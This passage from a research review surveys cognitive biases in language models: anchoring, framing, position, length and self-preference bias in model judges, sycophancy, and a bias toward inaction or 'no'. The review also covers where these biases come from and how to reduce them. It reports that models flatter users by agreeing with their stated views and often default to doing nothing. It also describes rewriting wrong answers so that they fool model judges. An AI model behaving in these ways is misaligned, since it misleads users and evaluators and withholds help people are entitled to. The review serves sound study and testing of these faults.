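Anchoring shifted every model's answers in the same direction as humans', and the average shift was equivalent to about 16 percentage points. Framing shifted every model's answers in the opposite direction from humans'. The loss aversion results also went in the opposite direction on average, but they varied so much across the five scenarios that the average could easily be due to the choice of scenarios.

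Five scenarios per bias is a serious limit. Running the marketing question ten more times would measure the effect in that scenario more precisely but add almost no information about anchoring in general, so Kraishan rightly counts each scenario as one observation, no matter how many times it was run. With five observations, an average has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to pass the usual significance test, instead of about 2. After a correction for testing six biases at once, only anchoring and framing passed.

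The negative signs may also be a mistake. Malberg and colleagues' simple formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan's does the reverse, so with the same k they give opposite signs for the same answers. Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's k as specified and says positive scores always mean the human direction. Both can be true only if the k in the dataset follows a different convention from the published formula. If it doesn't, the backwards framing effect is an ordinary framing effect with the wrong sign. That would be less surprising than the reported result, in which seven models rated things about two steps more favorably on a seven-point scale after reading the unfavorable description. The error might not affect the anchoring results, because the fuller version of Malberg and colleagues' formula measures each answer's distance from a reference value,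 which could be the anchor. Kraishan has released the data and code, so other researchers can settle the question. Until they do, the backwards results for framing and loss aversion are weak evidence.

Kraishan's comparison of reasoning with conversational models uses the size of the scores, so the sign doesn't affect it. The average size was larger for the reasoning model in all four families, by 0.031 overall, but the interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074. This is only weak evidence that reasoning made the models more biased, and no evidence that it made them less biased.

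Longer reasoning did not reliably help either, though the test covered a narrow range. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average at the highest setting, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit when reasoning was on. The limits had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which averaged between 1,300 and 1,650. The study did not test the much longer reasoning that the strongest models can do.

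Kraishan also added an instruction to the anchoring prompts to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models, but on average only by about 1.5 percentage points out of 16. The reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction adds only one line to the prompt and may be worth trying, but on these figures about nine tenths of the anchoring would remain.

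### Why the results on reasoning disagree

Ge and colleagues found that order and wording had almost no effect on reasoning models, but Kraishan found that reasoning models did no better than other models. Both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results.

The effect of framing or an anchor probably depends on whether the model can calculate an answer. Ge and colleagues' gambles all have expected values that a model can work out, and once it has done so, the wording has little influence. A model that writes several paragraphs about the marketing budget has nothing to calculate, and those paragraphs may build on the anchor.

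Some of Knipper and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One of their framing examples offers a choice between two surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Subtraction shows that the first is better. On the framing questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers 18% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-32B, a conversational model of the same family and size. On anchoring, the gap was much smaller, with 22% for QwQ-32B and 28% for Qwen2.5-32B. Results for other models fit the explanation less well. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave biased answers to 28% of the framing questions, hardly better than the 30% for Llama 3.3 70B.

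*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) starts from a related hypothesis, that models learned human biases along with the language people use to describe risky decisions. If so, a model should show the bias when the odds are part of a story about a worried manager, but not when they are stated alone. The paper tests this by giving five models the same odds in different stories and then as pure mathematics.

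The studies also differ in that Ge and colleagues compared models with different training, while Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each with reasoning on and off. Both findings could be right if training in mathematical reasoning changes how a model chooses even when it writes few or no reasoning steps.

Kraishan's measure of bias size may understate the benefit of reasoning. In the loss-aversion questions, the sure gain and the gamble swap positions between the two prompts, so a model that firmly takes the gamble both times scores 1 or −1, the largest possible size. When the gamble has the higher expected value, Ge and colleagues would count this choice as rational, but it counts as extreme bias when sizes are averaged. These questions make up a sixth of the test.

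Neither study compared calculation and judgement questions under the same conditions, so they don't prove that reasoning helps with calculation but not with judgement. Still, good results on gambles are a poor reason to skip an anchoring test on a model that will estimate budgets, damages or delivery times.

### Beliefs and preferences in older models

Judgements of probability sit between the two, since they are often expressed as everyday stories but have a right answer. Suppose 1% of insurance claims are fraudulent, and a check flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent is 90 / 585, or about 15%. People often give a much higher figure because they neglect the base rate, the 1% of all claims that are fraudulent.

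Bini and colleagues put ten belief questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. The questions tested for base-rate neglect, the gambler's fallacy (believing that a run of heads makes tails more likely) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone), among other errors. The four largest and most advanced models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) avoided the gambler's and conjunction fallacies in all 100 runs. Three of the four also got the base-rate question right every time, while Claude 3 Opus never did. On anchoring, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave rational answers, Llama 3 70B always gave human-like ones, and Claude 3 Opus's answers were split.

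The six questions about preferences gave the opposite result. On the paired $1,000 and $2,000 gambles, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched from the safe option to the gamble in every run, as most people do. Llama 3 70B chose the safe option both times in every run. On a question about ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, all four models answered in every run as people do.

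Bini and colleagues found the same split when they compared models within each developer's range. Advanced models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give a rational answer about beliefs, and 27 points more likely to give a human-like answer about preferences. Large models were 24 points more likely than smaller ones of the same generation to answer rationally about beliefs, but 33 points less likely to do so about preferences. Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more statistics from their training text, while training on people's ratings teaches them people's preferences, but they did not test this.

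Most of these biases were measured with a single question. When a model gives the same answer in all 100 runs, the result is very certain for that wording but is little evidence of how the model would answer a different one. The trend in preferences also seems not to have continued, since many newer models in later studies of gambles follow expected value closely.

A forecasting task provides broader evidence about beliefs. Bini and colleagues generated series of numbers with the formula

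x_t = μ + ρx_{t−1} + ε_t

where x_t is the current value, μ is a constant (here 0), ε_t is a random shock and ρ measures how much of the last value carries over. If the latest value is 50 and ρ is 0.2, the best forecast for the next value is 10. Someone who forecasts 30 is acting as if ρ were 0.6, and so expects the recent past to continue more than it will. People tend to make this mistake, especially when the true ρ is low.

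The models received a chart of 40 past values and forecast later ones over five rounds, with 100 series for each of six values of ρ. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value about as well as the formula for the series allows. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, overestimated ρ much as people do. The larger models also overestimated ρ when forecasting five steps ahead. Giving them the formula made even their forecasts of the next value worse, although it had made no difference to people in the original study.

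Telling a model to behave rationally had a modest effect. One added sentence asked it to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across all twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 points for beliefs, though the second figure is only weakly significant. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered rational answers on the three questions based on that theory by 29 points compared with the single sentence. Yechiam and Tarabeih found a similar effect when they showed models research on loss-averse people, which suggests that a description of a bias can act as an example to follow even when the prompt includes a warning against it.

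### Remembered answers

Bini and colleagues took most of their sixteen questions from famous experiments. These questions very likely appeared in the models' training data, along with explanations of how people answer them and why those answers are wrong. A model might therefore give a rational answer because it memorized the explanation, or a human-like answer because it memorized the experiment's result. Neither answer would be a good guide to how the model handles an unfamiliar problem at work.

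One way to check for memorisation is to keep the structure of a famous question and change its content. In Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment, people estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations after a wheel landed on 10 or 65. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) gave this question to six small open models but excluded it from the totals in case they had memorised it. The totals came from new questions, such as one about French-speaking countries, and from new pairs of anchors, such as 15 and 70.

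Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, instead of sampling answers, and then averaged the answers, weighted by probability. In most comparisons the average was higher with the high anchor, though the size of the shift varied greatly between models. Anchoring in these models therefore doesn't depend on having memorised the original question. But the new questions are also about membership of the United Nations and follow the same three-sentence pattern. The largest model tested, Llama 2 7B, is also far smaller and older than those in current use.

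A computer generated every series in the forecasting task from scratch, so no model could have remembered the next value. The evidence that larger models held more accurate beliefs is therefore stronger from the accurate short-term forecasts than from the textbook questions. The errors at five steps show how quickly that accuracy could fail.

Newly written scenarios, like those Malberg and colleagues published in 2024, also prevent word-for-word recall, but only until models are trained on them. Malberg and colleagues asked people not to train models on their set, but Kraishan's models date from 2025 or later, and outsiders can't easily tell whether every developer complied. An organisation can avoid the problem by writing pairs of prompts based on its own work and keeping them private.

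## Biases that models have of their own

Besides human biases such as anchoring and framing, models have biases that people lack or show only weakly. Several of these appear when a model compares things. A model judge, a language model used to grade model output, may prefer an answer because it comes first, is long, or was written by the judge itself. A model that gives advice may side with the user or recommend doing nothing, regardless of the facts.

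### Position bias

Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in a list. In the usual test, the order swap, the tester shows the model the same two options in separate requests, once in each order, and checks whether it picks the same one both times.

Suppose that a model judge compares 100 pairs of answers this way, which takes 200 requests.

| What the judge picks | Pairs |
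|---|---|
| The same answer in both orders | 70 |
| Whichever answer comes first | 24 |
| Whichever answer comes second | 6 |

The judge changed its choice on 30 of the 100 pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. It picked the first answer both times in 24 of those pairs and the second both times in the other 6. Overall, it picked the first answer in 118 of 200 requests, or 59% (once for each of the 70 consistent pairs and twice for each of the 24). That rate alone would look like a mild preference and hide most of the reversals. Some of the 30 reversals are probably random, but random reversals should favor each position about equally, and a split as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance only about once in 700 tests.

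Real judges can do much worse. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, used the order swap when they asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 27 sets of choices with recorded positions. The order decided 40% of the pairs in the median set, and between 8% and 84% across all sets. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one set, and GPT-3.5 chose the second text 89% of the time in another. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

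Averaging over both orders stops position bias from favoring either option, but it can also make a strong preference look slight. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first option 80% of the time and, in the remaining 20%, picks model-written text nine times out of ten. Over both orders, it would pick model-written text in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of cases. Looking separately at the pairs on which the model chose the same text in both orders helps reveal the preference.

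Newer models still have position bias in some settings. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten recent models moral dilemmas and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the list of permitted answers. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action 21 percentage points less often when the answer endorsing it came first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 33 points. The two Gemini models favoured the first answer instead, and replacing "yes" and "no" with other labels could reverse the direction of a model's bias. Reasoning reduced the bias, as it did with gambles. With reasoning at its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap fell from 13 points to 2.

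Labels, like order, can affect a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". A test that swaps the order of options should therefore use the same labels and layout as the real application.

### Length bias

A test for length bias has to change an answer's length and nothing else, because longer answers often contain more useful detail and a judge may prefer them for that reason. One way is to pad an answer with sentences that repeat what it already says, then ask the judge to compare the padded version with the original in both orders. A judge without length bias would pick the padded version no more than half the time.

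A more demanding test is to pad the worse of two answers. If the judge picks the wrong answer in 20% of pairs before the padding and 30% afterwards, the padding has lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a wide range of biases. They had a model rewrite the wrong answer to give it a particular feature, such as length or novelty, while keeping it wrong. Across seven small open models, the error rate rose by an average of 6.9 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

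That average covers every feature that worked, so it doesn't estimate length bias alone. It is also probably too high, because Lai and colleagues kept only the features that had raised the error rate on the same test questions. They then used the method to build a hard test, on which four out of five stronger models did no better than guessing. This suggests that a determined person could mislead these judges, but it doesn't give their error rate in ordinary use.

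Length can also distort tests of other biases. When Laurito and colleagues had models write abstracts for scientific papers, the abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones until the prompt set a limit. Without that limit, an apparent preference for model-written abstracts could have been a preference for longer ones.

### Self-preference

A judge that ranks its own answers above another model's may be favoring itself, or it may have written better answers. Its own scores can't settle which. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore bring in outside judges to grade the same answers:

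self-preference = W_judge − W_outside

where W_judge is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, and W_outside is the percentage in which the outside judges pick it.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while outside judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's self-preference is the difference between these rates, −2.2 points, so if anything it slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's judgments only with Llama's would have made Qwen look biased towards itself, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers just 50.0% of the time. Small models showed much more self-preference. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Two reasoning models scored 4.8 and 0.6.

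The outside judges were three other models, whose combined verdict agreed with human raters on 74 of 100 pairs. That agreement is high enough to detect a bias of 40 points, but differences of about two points could easily come from the outside judges' errors or from the choice of 500 questions.

Żatuchin's review of later studies suggests that self-preference is smaller and less regular than early reports implied. One study found that when strong judges preferred their own answers to questions with checkable answers, those answers were usually right. Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight judges favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's. Several studies found that judges favored models from their own family by roughly 3 to 12 points, so a judge may not be neutral toward a different model from the same developer.

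Style seems to account for part of the effect. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. If judges respond to style, and models write alike, a judge might favor any model's text over a person's.

### A shared taste for model-written text

Laurito and colleagues tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description written by a person and one by each of five models, and the same models then chose between a human version and a model version. For the products, the researchers first extracted features from the human text so that the models would write from the same facts. Thirteen research assistants made some of the same choices without knowing which version a person had written.

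| Item described by GPT-4 | People chose GPT-4's version | Models chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific paper | 61% | 78% |
| Film | 58% | 70% |

The human figures matter because a model that prefers model-written text may just be recognising better writing. But for products, people mostly preferred the human-written version, and the models strongly disagreed. The gap was smaller for text by GPT-3.5, where models preferred the model-written version 66% of the time for products and people 29%, and there was no real gap for films.

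Only six assistants judged each type of item. The 12-point gap on films could depend on who those six were, but the 53-point gap on products is hard to explain that way. The film result is also weaker because the models wrote their summaries from the title and year alone, so the two versions may have differed in content as well as style.

The five models were both writers and choosers, so Żatuchin could test whether each especially favoured its own text. For each type of item, the results form a grid of 25 percentages, five of which are for models judging their own text. On products, those five averaged 78.8% and the other twenty 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. The premium was −1.0 for papers, 5.4 for films and 1.9 overall, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also recalculated the overall premium for all 120 ways of pairing the five choosers with the five writers. Seventeen of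 these gave a premium at least as large as the real pairing, so chance could easily explain the overall premium.

The models therefore shared a preference for model-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own. The data would almost certainly have revealed an average extra preference of 5 points, but could have missed one of 2 or 3. Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The counts come from the original researchers' public files, so others can repeat the calculation.

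### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated view because the user holds it. Researchers test for it by attaching different opinions to the same question. Suppose a model assesses the same 100 business plans three times, and approves 60 when the user gives no opinion, 80 when the user likes the plan and 45 when the user dislikes it. Changing the user's opinion from dislike to like raised the approval rate by 35 percentage points. As with an anchor, the added opinion must carry no information, so a remark that the cash-flow figures don't add up would spoil the test.

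A model that tends to affirm any statement can look sycophantic if the test prompts always say that a plan is good and ask whether the model agrees. Huang found this tendency to affirm in several recent models, using prompts in which the user expressed no view. Testing with prompts that call the plan good, prompts that call it bad, and prompts that give no opinion helps to separate this tendency from sycophancy.

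The tendency may also have changed over time. Huang cites Parikh's *Tag Questions and the Generational Reversal of Sycophancy Across 45 Language Models* (2026), which reports a trend across generations of models on questions that end with a phrase inviting agreement, such as "isn't it?". Huang's own tests of yes/no answers found no such trend by release date.

### Doing nothing and saying no

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that this bias is stronger in models than in people. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then tested reworded dilemmas and everyday ones from Reddit.

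404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. For example, a model might about half the time advise someone to quit a job to help others, yet almost always advise staying in a job that helps others.

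Cheung and colleagues also found a bias towards the answer "no". They asked whether someone was wrong to do something and, separately, whether the same person was wrong not to do it. Rewording the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that training had neither.

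In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) object that the test of omission bias used only 13 dilemmas and one type of moral conflict. They built 218 dilemmas, each in two versions with opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is now suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects. The model has to say whether the driver should intervene. If it answers "no" both times, the deer suffers in one version and dies in the other, so the model is favoring inaction rather than an outcome. Answering "yes" both times shows a bias toward action.

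| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The two columns of inconsistent answers need to be compared, because a model that answered at random would say "no" both times in a quarter of cases without favoring inaction. Most of the 13 models leaned clearly towards inaction, but Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did not. Asking the eight models in the main test to think step by step lowered their average rate of double "no" from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of double "yes" from 6% to 14%.

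These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only cases on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. In a random draw from the full pool, the average for the eight models was 17% instead of 30%. The study also can't confirm that models are worse than people, because it has no human comparison. And because "no" always means inaction in these questions, a model that prefers the word "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction.

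### What a yes/no answer mixes together

Huang used 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million requests to separate the effect of the word from other influences. Some questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action and others asked whether it opposed it, so a consistent model would reverse its answer when the wording changed. The test also varied the order of "yes" and "no".

Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off illustrate the calculation. When "yes" came first, the model endorsed a course of action 91 points less often if endorsing it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". When "no" came first, the gap was 49 points. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the bias toward the word "no". Half the difference, 21 points, is the bias toward the last option. Almost none of the gap came from a bias against affirming the statement itself.

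To measure that reluctance, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. This exposed a different bias in GPT-5.6 Luna. With reasoning off, its gap in the ordinary yes/no test was only 8 points, which could be chance. With neutral labels, it favored the affirmative answer by 42 points. It tended to answer that it approved when asked if it approved, and that it opposed when asked if it opposed. Presumably a bias against the word "yes" had cancelled this out in the ordinary test. More reasoning reduced the preference for affirmative answers to 22 points.

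Not all models share the tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Several newer ones tend to say "yes", and Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning showed only small effects of any kind. The bias was largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view, so a test made up of easy cases could make a biased model look unbiased.

Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, and used other models to classify them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and never classified the same answer as favoring opposite courses of action. The decisions also correlated with the models' separate numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. An organisation that needs a yes or no may be safer letting the model explain its decision first and extracting the verdict afterwards.

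### Screening, ranking and grading

If an employer had a model compare applicants two at a time, always in alphabetical order, position bias would favor the same people every time. Applicants who write their own letters might also lose out to those who use a model. Laurito and colleagues warn that people may have to pay for access to a good model to avoid this disadvantage. They didn't test job applications, but their results for abstracts make the risk plausible, because abstracts are also text used to judge the quality of someone's work. An employer can check for the yes/no effect by asking the model about the same applicants twice, once whether to interview them and once whether to reject them.

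When a shopping assistant ranks products, a seller may gain more by having a language model rewrite the description than by improving the product. If several assistants prefer model-written text, one rewrite would work on all of them. List order also matters. In the product tests, Llama 3.1 70B recommended the first item 73% of the time.

A model may also have to choose between a person's forecast and a program's. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate their trust in each. All eight rated human experts higher on average. But when the models saw ten past predictions from each source and had to bet on one, they chose the algorithm too often, though each source was more accurate in half the trials. In a repeat with newer models in January 2026, the bias in the bets was much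 weaker, while the stated ratings more often favored the algorithm. Because a model's trust ratings may not match its choices, the choices need to be tested directly.

Position bias can also produce a false winner when one model grades others. Suppose the judge in the example of 100 pairs compares an old system with a new one, and its 70 consistent verdicts split evenly, 35 each. If the new system's answers always come first, it wins 35 + 24 = 59 comparisons to 41, although the consistent verdicts show no difference between the two. Judging each pair in both orders removes this advantage. Using judges from several developers should dilute any preference for one family of models, but the judges may all share a preference for model-written text, so a company that compares its staff's replies to customers with a model's replies would need people to grade at least some of them.

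## Where the biases come from and what reduces them

Song and colleagues name three sources of bias in models: the text that models learn from, their architecture (the design of the network), and human ratings of their answers. Developers train models on these ratings, and the people who give them have biases of their own.

### The training text

If the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, reflects people's errors of judgement, the model may learn those errors. In later stages, called fine-tuning, developers train the model on smaller datasets, such as instructions paired with good responses.

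Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by training two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own fine-tuning instructions and, separately, on each other's. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They then measured 32 biases in the twelve models, mostly with Malberg and colleagues' pairs of prompts. Models with the same base should have similar biases if pretraining caused them, as should models trained on the same instructions if fine-tuning did.

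Models with the same base were more alike than models that shared instructions. Itzhak and colleagues used a score that runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other group. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instructions gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B fine-tuned by other developers showed the same pattern. Even 0.104 is close to zero, so the groups overlapped a lot.

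Fine-tuning still had a large effect on how strong a bias was. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the original T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.50 after. OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most base models still shifted in the same direction, so pretraining seems to have determined that direction.

The experiment can't show that the text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. It tested only fine-tuning on example responses, so the result is compatible with Ge and colleagues' conclusion that training in mathematical reasoning nearly removed the effects of order and wording.

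*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked at the text more directly, although it studied social stereotypes rather than errors of judgement. It compared the probabilities that various models gave to paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, at more than 780 points saved during training. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little after that, including during fine-tuning.

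They also measured how strongly the words in each sentence go together in the training text, using

PMI = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) )

where p(a) and p(b) are how often each word occurs and p(a, b) is how often they occur together. If two words each appear in 1% of passages, chance alone would put them together in 1 passage in 10,000. If they actually appear together in 4, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is 2 (with logarithms to base 2). At the start of training, these associations had no relation to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, stereotypes with stronger associations in the text also got stronger preferences from the model.

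Changing the training text had mixed effects on bias. Removing Reddit moved gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, while race scores improved on one test and worsened on the other. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Ten models that differed only in their random seed varied by 19 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance, though by only 4 points overall on the same test.

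### The architecture

A model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from the tokens before it, but not from those after it. The last token therefore draws on the first one both directly and through the tokens in between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this favors early positions, and that the effect grows with the number of layers.

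Two other features favor late positions. Residual connections carry each token's existing information past the attention step, and the methods for encoding position often give nearby tokens more weight. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe a layer as

R = (1 − m)I + mA

where A contains the shares of attention that each token gives to the others, I leaves every token unchanged, and m is the weight on attention. Multiplying the R of every layer gives each token's influence on the final position, from which the model predicts the next token.

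In this example, each of three tokens spreads its attention equally over itself and any earlier tokens. The table gives each token's influence on the final position.

| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only (m = 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only (m = 1) | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, half residual (m = 0.5) | 32% | 24% | 44% |

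The first token soon dominates with attention alone, but adding residual connections leaves the middle token with the least influence. Real models are similarly known to neglect the middle of long texts. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated m separately for each layer of real models. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory based on attention alone.

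The theory explains why position matters, but not why some models favor the first option and others the last, or why new labels can reverse a model's preference. So training or the wording of the question must also matter.

### Human ratings

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become a reward that the main model learns to increase. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, those answers will earn a higher reward.

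Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer y is

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward, β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and that agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user. At a β of 1, the rate of agreement rises to 40%, and at a β of 2 it rises to 65%. A model that never agreed with the false belief in the first place would not start to, because the formula only multiplies existing probabilities.

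Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement and that the models' behavior shifted in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising during this stage. Any sycophancy the model already had would remain.

### How a conversation changes the answers

Most tests of bias use a single prompt, but people often ask a model questions in the middle of a conversation. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models on nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' set. Each model answered with no earlier user message, after a neutral message, and after a message that displayed one of the nine biases. Pairing every bias in the message with every bias in the question, 300 times each, gave 24,300 cases. The table shows the average size of the bias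 score for four of the models.

| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A biased message raised the score in six of the eight models, but most of the effect came from having any message at all. A neutral message raised the score in seven models, and in most of those a biased message raised it less. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that the models learned in training to resist obvious bias. A user's message that displayed a particular bias, such as anchoring, did not make a model especially prone to that bias. The planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a task will take, was the only bias that increased in all eight models.

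The scores are hard to interpret because they don't show the direction of the bias. On Malberg and colleagues' similar measure, a program that answered at random scored 0.54, so a rise from 0.350 to 0.436 could mean that answers became less consistent rather than more biased in the way people are. The paper reporting the rise also describes its scoring in two ways, once as a ratio of numerical answers and once as a three-point mark from an answer key. Still, the neutral messages changed the results enough that anyone testing a chatbot should include some ordinary conversation before the question.

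### Instructions and formulas

The easiest correction is to ask for better reasoning, but Bini and colleagues found that telling models to act as rational investors had only a modest effect. When they instead told models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors, the share of rational answers to questions about preferences fell by 3.9 percentage points, perhaps simply because the models were playing the role they were given.

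Bini and colleagues also added the correct procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor instruction. The model had to list the possible levels of wealth, calculate the utility of each, multiply by the probabilities and add up the results. On the three questions based on prospect theory, this did no better than the instruction alone. They suggest that too much information gets in the way. The procedure also left the model to pick its own utility function, which may have made an easy question harder. In their forecasting task, supplying the right equation made the larger models' forecasts worse.

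Some of these tests measured accuracy, because the forecasts and the questions about beliefs have right answers. But Bini and colleagues did not try the corrections on practical work. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also found that prompts sometimes changed models' economic biases, but not reliably.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested warnings suited to different kinds of bias on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For judgement scenarios, the prompt included an instruction to rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes. They counted an answer as accurate if it was the same as in the control prompt, even though that answer could be wrong. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on average with this instruction. It rose by 6.6 points for framing but fell by 21 for hyperbolic discounting, the habit of giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

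Warnings seemed to work much better on opinion questions, where a measure of independence from position rose by 40.5 points. But the corrected prompts also shuffled the options, which may explain part of the rise, and opinions have no right answer. On questions that invite stereotypes, accuracy rose by 5.9 points. The prompt had told the models to say "Unknown" if unsure, and the right answer to the ambiguous questions was that nobody could tell, so a model that only said "Unknown" more often would also have improved.

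### Asking whether the answer could be wrong

Asking people why their first answer might be mistaken helps them make better decisions. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) tried this technique on three examples, mainly with ChatGPT-4o. In one, the model had matched the name Sara with words about home and John with words about careers. Asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes. In another, it had answered a medical question about a disorder of an invented organ, and after the follow-up it pointed out that the disorder appeared to be fictional. In the third, it had described the idea that too much choice puts people off without mentioning that a large review found an average effect of almost zero, and after the follow-up it acknowledged that the idea is disputed.

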